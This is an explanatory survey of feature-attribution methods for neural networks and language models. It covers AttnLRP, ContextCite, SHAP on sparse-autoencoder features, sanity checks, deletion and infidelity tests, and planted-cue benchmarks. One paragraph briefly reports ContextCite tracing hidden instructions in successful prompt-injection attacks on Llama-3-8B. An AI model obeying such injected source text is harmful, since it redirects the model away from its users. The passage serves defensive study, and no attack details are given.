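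In one example, Mixtral 8x7B was given a paragraph on the history of geology and answered "Ibn Sina" when asked who had proposed explanations for earthquakes and the formation of mountains. AttnLRP produces one number for each token of the paragraph, and its heat map highlighted the full name "Ibn Sina" in the text. Grad-CAM missed the first letter of the name, integrated gradients was noisy, and CP-LRP looked like random noise. The AttnLRP map is plausible, but it mostly shows where the answer appears. A user who wants to know why the model chose Ibn Sina over al-Biruni, another Persian scholar in the paragraph, learns little from it.

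The ranking of the methods depends on the test. In the table, the removal test measures how much more the prediction worsens when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first than when the lowest-ranked are. The answer test gives the share of questions for which the top-ranked token was inside the correct answer. The last column, from *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gives the correlation between each method's scores and the effect of deleting single tokens.

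| Method | Removal test, Llama 2-7B | Answer test, Mixtral 8x7B | Correlation with deletion, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 56% | Not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 68% | −0.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 9.79 | 91% | Not reported |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 50% | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 96% | 0.22 |

The BERT figures are for short film reviews. On longer reviews, the two LRP variants were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Deletion is also an imperfect standard because it misses evidence that another token duplicates. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may differ on current ones.

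You et al. also show that AttnLRP isn't implementation invariant, meaning it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, splitting each product equally gives the factors contributions of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the contributions are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives each factor 8 in either order. The AttnLRP scores of two small attention networks without softmax, which computed the same function in different orders, had a correlation of only 0.79. The practical effect on language models is less certain, because standard attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering.

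Some propagation methods also omit parts of the transformer outside attention. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier methods ignore the positional encoding, which represents word order, and so lose some of the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP software for transformers applied its rules only within the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them. Anyone who reports LRP results for a transformer should therefore name the variant.

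### Removing sentences from the context

A user who checks an answer against a long document may need to know which sentences led to it, not which word pieces. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find them with a method similar to LIME:

1. Split the source text into sentences and choose a statement in the answer.
2. Remove a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
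3. Compute the probability p that the model would generate the same statement from what remains, given the question and the answer so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then fit a weighted sum to log(p/(1 − p)), with one weight per sentence and a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
5. Report the weights as the sentences' scores.

The penalty keeps the number of runs low, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs.

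In one example, the question asked for a musician who had both collaborated with the band King Crimson and put out a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B answered Steven Wilson, and named the album *Grace for Drowning*. ContextCite gave these sentences the highest scores:

| Content of the source sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| *Grace for Drowning* is Wilson's second solo album | 1.82 |
| The album came out on 26 September 2011 | 1.79 |
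| Wilson is an English musician | 1.71 |
| Wilson has worked with King Crimson, among others | 1.46 |

In the fitted model, removing the sentence with a score of 1.82 divides the odds of the statement by about 6. The scores are close together because the answer combines several facts.

These scores identify sentences that caused the statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence still gets a high score, and the user can read the sentence and see the mistake. Low scores are harder to interpret. For a question about the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, the highest score was only 0.04. The answer may have come from the model's training, or several sentences may have contained the same information, which a weighted sum can't represent well.

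Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single-sentence deletion. With 32 runs, it matched or beat all of them at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of the answer. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B that used instructions hidden in the source, ContextCite gave the hidden text the top score 90 times. In another test, the researchers planted text in an article about a town in New York, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article. ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the planted text, and the model refused even without the planted text.

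The method works without access to the network's layers, but it needs the model's probability for a given text, which a provider may not disclose. Each run also has to process the remaining context again. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for single-sentence deletion, for example by running the deletions on a smaller model, but smaller substitutes produce scores that match the original model's less closely.

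### Attribution to internal features

Attribution can also divide a prediction among values inside the network. AttnLRP works backward from the output to the input and computes a relevance score for every neuron along the way. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to the small model Phi-1.5, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was active mainly in texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but changing both at once doesn't reveal how much the cold neuron mattered on its own.

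A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, call them "the leading tool" for breaking down the internal representations of large language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, list input attribution as a common tool alongside sparse autoencoders, classifiers trained on internal values, and the model's own written reasoning. These descriptions suggest that input attribution is standard but not dominant for language models, though neither measures actual use.

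Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP identifies the autoencoder features that affect a model's behaviour. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They computed SHAP scores for both classifiers' predictions and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.

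To measure each feature's real effect, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". They tested the 116 features that the linear classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. "Importance" compares only their sizes, while "direction" also takes their signs into account.

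| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Classifier's own weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP scores were weakly related to how much a feature mattered and not reliably related to the direction of its effect, partly because the scores were averaged. A linear classifier's SHAP scores depend on how far each feature is from its average. Over many sentences that difference averages out to nearly zero, so the sign of the result is largely chance. In a separate test of only active features on 100 sentences, scores for individual sentences matched direction better than the averages did, but their correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09.

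The SHAP scores explain the classifiers, but the interventions changed GPT-2, so a score could be faithful to the classifier and still fail to predict what GPT-2 does. The result is a reason not to use SHAP on an added classifier to find out what causes a language model's behavior, but it is not evidence that SHAP misdescribes the classifier.

The researchers also edited sentences to create a known cause. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't in 79% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When they deleted the only opinion word in a sentence, SHAP did so in 52%. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A user who asks why a review did not count as positive may therefore get a poor answer.

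### Models trained for faithful attribution

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that explanations of ordinary language models are unreliable because nothing in the training makes them reliable. They propose two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing a word. If the predicted change in the logit is Δ̂ and the observed change is Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must stay below a chosen tolerance.
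- Validity: the intervention produces a kind of input or internal state that the model encountered in training.

Replacing a word with zeros violates the validity condition for most language models, because their training included no such input. Guide Labs trained its model, Steerling-8B, to fill in words hidden behind a mask token, so the mask has a learned meaning of "no information here". The company uses the mask as the reference for integrated gradients. This reference is better founded than zeros, but the path from the mask to a word passes through mixtures of the two, which the model wasn't trained on.

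Steerling-8B also has a layer of concepts just before its output. Guide Labs labelled the training text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model learned additional ones without labels. Each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so setting a concept to zero in that layer always removes exactly its contribution. For example, if a concept contributes 4 to a logit of 7, setting it to zero lowers the logit to 3. This guarantee doesn't extend to the earlier layers, which determine how active each concept is.

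In the trained model, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so people can't necessarily understand 88% of a prediction. A language model rated how well the labelled concepts matched the words they promote, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller versions, the concept measures improved as the developers used more computing power. The concept measures don't test whether the scores for input words predict the effect of masking those words.

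A steering experiment shows why validity matters. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about a chosen concept by adding that concept's direction to its internal values. The concept appeared more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but text quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they were steered. The researchers attribute both problems to the model never having encountered such changes in training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage.

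## Testing faithfulness by changing the model or the input

Nobody knows the correct attribution for most trained networks, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly. Some tests change the network and check whether the attribution changes too, because an explanation of a network has to depend on that network. Other tests change the input and compare the effect on the output with what the attribution predicts.

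### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that change the network. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so the attribution should change. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a tester can shuffle a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

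The label test trains a second network on the same images after shuffling their labels. This network can only memorise the labels, so its attributions should differ from those of a network that learned the real ones. If the attribution for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran the label test on the small networks, which learned more than 95% of the shuffled training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by a Grad-CAM map.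 Their heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the scores' signs. When the researchers randomized the weights near the output, the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell almost to zero. Without the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights.

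A four-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose the pixel values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a linear model has the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2. Gradient times input gives the attributions 0, 0, 3 and −2. With random weights of −1, 2, −2 and 3, the attributions are 0, 0, −2 and 3. The correlation between the two sets of attributions is −0.96. Without the signs it is 0.85, because the dark pixels score zero whatever the weights. A heat map that shows only absolute values can therefore look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

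### Why DeepLIFT passes

Adebayo and colleagues mention DeepLIFT but did not test it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested it in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), along with other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. They used 200 images for each of three networks, including the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods to pass. Guided backpropagation and several common variants of layer-wise relevance propagation were among those that failed. The simple rule for layer-wise relevance propagation, which matches gradient times input in such networks, did not have this problem.

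Many of the failures come from rules that pass back only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. The explanations of classes A and B start at different neurons:

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
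| 2 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 |

After four layers, the two explanations are nearly identical, although the classes had nothing in common at the start. Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of positive shares behave this way under fairly general conditions. On VGG-16, one such rule produced nearly the same heat map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

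DeepLIFT avoids losing information from the later layers because a negative weight can change the sign of a contribution. When the researchers removed this sign change, DeepLIFT also lost that information.

A DeepLIFT heat map can mislead the eye even when the method passes the test. DeepLIFT's last step multiplies each score by the feature's difference-from-reference, which can make the outline of the image appear in the heat map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured this effect for integrated gradients on Inception. After they randomised the weights, the similarity to the original map was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. They say the same effect occurs in DeepLIFT, and found that DeepLIFT without the multiplication was sensitive to the weights.

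The effect was much weaker for text. On a BERT model that classifies film reviews, both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as the weights did. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers that represent it, and positive and negative terms largely cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used only about ten examples for each model, but the check they recommend is easy to do. They suggest computing the attribution with and without the multiplication and comparing the two.

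### Criticisms of the weight test

Researchers often use the amount of change in the weight test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this rewards noise. The usual measure is the structural similarity index, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

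where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near 0, so a method that produces random numbers gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why gradient methods do so well.

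Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful attribution should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers compute. Strongly active neurons tend to keep their influence too. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly change the output.

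Binder and colleagues then compared the weight test with a removal test on 1,000 photographs, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation found regions that mattered more to the prediction than those found by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The weight test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three. They still accept that attributions must depend on the weights, but they recommend using the weight test only as a pass-or-fail check.

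An attribution method can also fail the randomization test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar heat maps could be correct for both. They therefore joined photographs in pairs and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, while ignoring the object from another, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task, highlighting only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

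Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't contradict the failure that Sixt and colleagues found. Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the last, and the guided backpropagation maps didn't reflect changes to the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld instead compared the trained network with one in which every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that the maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, but Sixt and colleagues traced the unchanged maps for the early layers to a bug in the code. Guided backpropagation can therefore show which object a network responds to without showing how the last layers use that information to choose a class.

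### Revised versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to address noise. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the attributions of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also starts randomising at the input end, so that the lower layers can't preserve the original pattern. Averaging removed part of the gradient methods' advantage. The largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so either noise accounts for only a small part of the gap or the averaging removes only some of the noise.

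Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps at all. It measures how much more disordered the attribution becomes after all the weights are random:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original attribution, ê is the attribution for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. If half the values fall in one bin and half in another, the entropy is 0.69. If they spread evenly over four bins after randomisation, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is 1. A positive score means that the attribution became more complex, as it should for a network whose output no longer follows a pattern. A method that always returns noise gets a low score because its entropy is already high before randomisation.

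Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and no method was consistently the best. The efficient version is also quicker because it needs only the trained network and one random network. But an attribution could become more disordered for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, so this version too is better for checking attribution methods than for ranking them.

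### Deletion and insertion

A method can pass the weight test even if its highest-scoring features are not the ones that matter. Removal tests check this by keeping the network fixed and changing the input. The tester sets features to their reference values one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is accurate, the resulting deletion curve should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from the reference and restores the features in the same order, so it should rise quickly. Each curve can be summarised by its mean height.

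In the model f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d, with every feature equal to 1 and a reference value of 0, the correct ranking is a, b, c, d. The table compares this ranking with a poor one.

| Order | Output during deletion | Mean height | Output during insertion | Mean height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 | 4.25 |
| c, d, b, a | 6, 5, 5, 3, 0 | 4 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 6 | 2 |

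Researchers who work with text often use two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the highest-ranked features, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those features. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that the ranking is faithful. With the top two features of the correct ranking, a and b, comprehensiveness is 6 − 1 = 5 and sufficiency is 6 − 5 = 1. With c and d at the top, comprehensiveness is 1 and sufficiency is 5.

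These tests use only the order of the features. Scores of 300, 2, 1 and 0 would give the same curves as the correct scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the tests can't show whether a contribution of $40 to an insurance premium is the right amount. They can also give different rankings the same result. In the alarm network from the first section, either abnormal value is enough to keep the alarm on, so the output during deletion is 1, 1, 0 whichever value is deleted first.

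A measure called fidelity also uses the sizes of the scores. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the correlation between the sum of the scores for a set of removed features and the actual change in the output, computed over many different sets. For the example above, with one feature removed at a time, the correct scores have a correlation of 1, while scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0 have a correlation of only 0.2. But correlation ignores scale, so scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0 would also get 1, even though the nonzero scores are twice as large as they should be.

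### Infidelity

Infidelity corrects this by measuring the error itself. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for any kind of change to the input. When the change consists of removing a set of features S, the formula is

infidelity = E_S [ (Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without S)))² ]

where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i and E_S is the average over the sets that the tester removes. The sum is the change that the attribution predicts, and the difference f(x) − f(x without S) is the change that occurs. Lower values are better. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe infidelity as a generalisation of completeness. If the tester always removes every feature, an attribution has zero infidelity exactly when it is complete.

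In the alarm network with both inputs at 1, DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution of 0.5. These contributions correctly predict that removing both inputs will lower the output by 1. They also predict that removing one input will lower the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't change, so the squared error is 0.25. The table compares this attribution with two others.

| Contributions of i₁ and i₂ | Error, i₁ removed | Error, i₂ removed | Error, both removed | Average |
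|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If a tester removes only one input at a time, the gradient's attributions of 0 and 0 are perfect. If the tester removes both together, 0.5 and 0.5 are better. Averaged over all three removals, the best attribution is one third for each input, which isn't complete. No two numbers could predict all three changes, because the effect of removing both inputs isn't the sum of the effects of removing each. Faithfulness therefore depends on the intervention, and a study that reports an infidelity score needs to state which sets of features it removed and how often.

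Infidelity scores are also hard to compare between networks. Infidelity is measured in squared units of the output, so multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies it by 100 without changing which class the network chooses. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that infidelity on Inception fell sharply when they replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. The resulting explanation is more accurate, but it describes the modified network, so it doesn't help a user who needs to understand the original.

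### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Every removal test has to replace the removed features with something. A photograph with grey squares or a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the test can't show whether the cause is the missing evidence or the strange input. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because these keep the image's colours and remove only its texture. They acknowledge that their images are still partly implausible.

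Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution in 2018, called remove and retrain, or ROAR. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies it to heat maps as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training image.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, up to a chosen percentage.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images.
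4. Repeat with larger percentages and see how far the accuracy falls.

The new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, so such images are no longer unlike its training data. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information needed for the task.

Comparing six attribution methods at five percentages, with five training runs for each combination to average out chance, requires training 150 networks. An ordinary deletion test needs only the original network.

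ROAR also measures what information remains in the data, not what the original network used. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and the original network uses only x₁. A faithful attribution ranks x₁ first. After the tester removes x₁ from the training data, a new network can learn the same task from x₂, and the accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR then gives the correct attribution a poor score. Removing features can even add information. If an attribution traces the shape of each digit, removing those pixels leaves a hole in that shape, and the new network can learn to identify the digit from the hole.

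Sixt and colleagues cite results in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on ROAR, both worse than a random ranking. The test therefore didn't distinguish the two methods, even though only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers. A poor ROAR score is weak evidence against a method when the data contain many redundant features, as photographs do.

A newer approach hides parts of the input during the network's original training, to prepare it for their removal in testing. Madsen and colleagues did this for text when they trained Steerling-8B, hiding anywhere from none to all of the words. A tester can therefore remove any number of words without retraining, and can use the same network to test every attribution method.

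Training a network on texts with some words hidden avoids the repeated retraining that ROAR requires, and it lets researchers test the network that people actually use. It doesn't help with a network that has already been trained on complete texts. The texts in a deletion test may also remain somewhat unfamiliar to the network, because training hides words at random, whereas the test hides the most important ones first. For example, random hiding would rarely remove every word of praise from a film review and keep all the others.

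### Stability under small changes

Stability tests make changes to the input that are too small to matter and check that the attribution hardly moves. Kiourti and colleagues give a common measure, called sensitivity:

sensitivity = max ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂

Here g(x) is the attribution for the input x, and ‖·‖₂ is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The maximum covers all inputs x̃ that have the same predicted class as x and differ from it by at most a small amount ρ in each feature. In the earlier example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, the score from gradient times input jumped by 10.1 while the output and DeepLIFT's contribution each rose by only 0.1, so the instability comes from gradient times input.

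Stability by itself is not evidence of faithfulness. A program that draws the same heat map for every input has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the average sensitivity of integrated gradients on Inception and found 0.29 for the trained network and 0.32 after randomising all its layers, so the explanations were almost as stable without the network's learned weights.

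An unstable attribution can also be correct. If two inputs have the same reference, completeness requires their total contributions to differ by exactly f(x) − f(x̃), so a large change in the output forces a large change in the contributions. For the function 1000 · max(0, x − 10), a rise in x from 10 to 10.1 raises the output from 0 to 100, and any complete attribution must also rise by 100. The method would score worse on a sensitivity test because it accurately described an unstable model.

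Kiourti and colleagues argue that most stability tests make this mistake because they choose similar inputs by appearance. They added random noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. The copies still looked like the original to a person, but the network classified many of them differently, so it was reasonable for their attributions to differ. Keeping only the copies with the same predicted class doesn't fully solve this problem, because their logits can still be far apart.

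Their own measure, output similarity-based robustness, averages the change in the attribution over inputs that are close to the original and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class. They find such inputs by training a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated. They tested the measure on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a badly trained classifier, and concluded that it separates the attribution method's weaknesses from the classifier's better than existing measures do. The measure requires a lot of computation because every input needs its own generative network.

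Two inputs can also have similar logits for different reasons. The alarm network outputs 1 when only i₁ is abnormal and when only i₂ is. The correct contributions of i₁ and i₂ are 1 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 1 in the second, so a faithful attribution has to change completely even though the output stays the same. The limit on the distance between inputs excludes such pairs only if it is small enough, and how small depends on the network.

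## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

The tests in the previous section don't require a known correct attribution. Researchers can get closer to one by building a dataset in which only certain features give information about the label, as Shrikumar and colleagues did by inserting motifs into simulated DNA. They then train a network on the data, confirm that it uses those features, and check whether the attribution method finds them.

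### Why each step is needed

If a researcher adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, a network trained on these images could still rely on the tumours instead, so an attribution that leaves out the watermark might be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevent this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by first weakening the link between the labels and the original images. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the watermark according to the new labels.

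A network that uses only the tumours has an expected accuracy of at most 80% when r = 0.8 and only 50% when r = 0.5. A network that reaches 95% must therefore be using the watermark. The test set has to be large enough to rule out luck. Random guessing gets at least 15 of 20 images right about 2% of the time, but it almost never gets 150 of 200 right.

The last step measures the share of the attribution that falls in the planted region R:

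share = Σ_{i∈R} |aᵢ| / Σᵢ |aᵢ|

If only the planted cue predicts the label, this share should be close to 1. R must include every place where a cue could have appeared, because its absence is also evidence. For example, if one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can classify every image by checking only the top edge, so an attribution that highlights an empty top edge is then correct.

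An earlier test with dogs and birds skipped the first step. It gave each class its own background and treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was also accurate on images of the animals alone, so there was no reason to expect all the attribution to fall on the background.

They ran their own test on photographs of birds, with five kinds of cue, including watermarks, blurring and changes in brightness. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with 40% for a random heat map. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that a network had relied on the absence of one.

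### Simulated brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Nobody knows exactly which part of a real recording carries the information a network needs. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) therefore compares twelve attribution methods on simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes. The researchers trained convolutional networks on three tasks, each at five noise levels.

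| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise | Chance | Closest to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mainly when a brief signal occurs and whether it is positive or negative | 99.5% | 73.7% | 25% | DeepLIFT |
| Frequency | One of four frequency bands | 98.0% | 42.0% | 25% | DeepLIFT |
| Location | Left or right half of the brain | 99.0% | 71.7% | 50% | Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM |

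For timing and frequency, the researchers used the share defined above, which they call relevance mass accuracy. For location, they measured how similar the pattern of scores was to the true pattern of signal strength, because a signal from one place in the brain reaches every electrode to some extent.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input, which are equivalent here, did slightly worse than DeepLIFT on timing and frequency. A small gap is to be expected, because DeepLIFT used an all-zero reference and so could differ from them mainly through the network's biases.

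Grad-CAM did poorly on timing because its heat maps are too coarse. It was among the best on location, although its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods as noise increased. ScoreCAM was equally close to the true locations, but its heat maps stayed similar after the researchers randomised the weights or labels, so its accuracy may come more from the recording than from what the network had learned. The heat maps from DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input all changed as they should. Plain gradients, the most common method in the EEG studies the researchers reviewed, failed these tests, although they had passed similar ones on images.

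Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for general use, and Grad-CAM for location when the network is accurate. Their results are an imperfect measure of faithfulness for two reasons. The correct answer marks where the simulator put the signal, but a network might need only the signal's peak, or recognise one class by the absence of another's signal. Also, a network with 42% accuracy has missed much of the signal, so a poor score at that noise level may reflect the network rather than the attribution method.

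### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, the label depends on which of two words appears. In another, both words appear and their order determines the label. The researchers mixed these texts with the original data. A network trained on the mixed data reached nearly 100% accuracy on new texts with planted words, which shows that it had learned the rule. A network trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which shows that nothing else in them predicted the label.

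The table gives the share of planted words among the top-ranked words for short film reviews. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
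| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, which the software must reduce to one score. If the list is 3 and −3, its average is 0 but its length is 4.2. For BERT, the choice between average and length, which a paper might not report, made the difference between the best method and one of the worst. However, the length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

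Gradient times input found every planted single word in the LSTM and fewer than a third in BERT. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. A method that has passed such a test on one network must therefore be tested again on another.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for, but an investigator who uses attributions to find faults in a network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that a network used a cue such as this tag, they added the cue to images from other classes and measured how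 often the prediction switched to the cue's class. The rate had to be above 85% for a network to count as defective and below 10% for it to count as normal.

They then measured how similar the heat maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The figures are for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Desired result | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
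| Defective network's map and the correct map, tag present | High | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Defective and normal networks' maps, tag absent | Low | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Defective and normal networks' maps, tag present | Low | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The first row shows that the methods could confirm an investigator's suspicion about a visible tag. They worked poorly for a blurred background, even when the investigator knew about it. The third row shows false alarms, where the maps also highlighted the tag for the normal network, which didn't use it.

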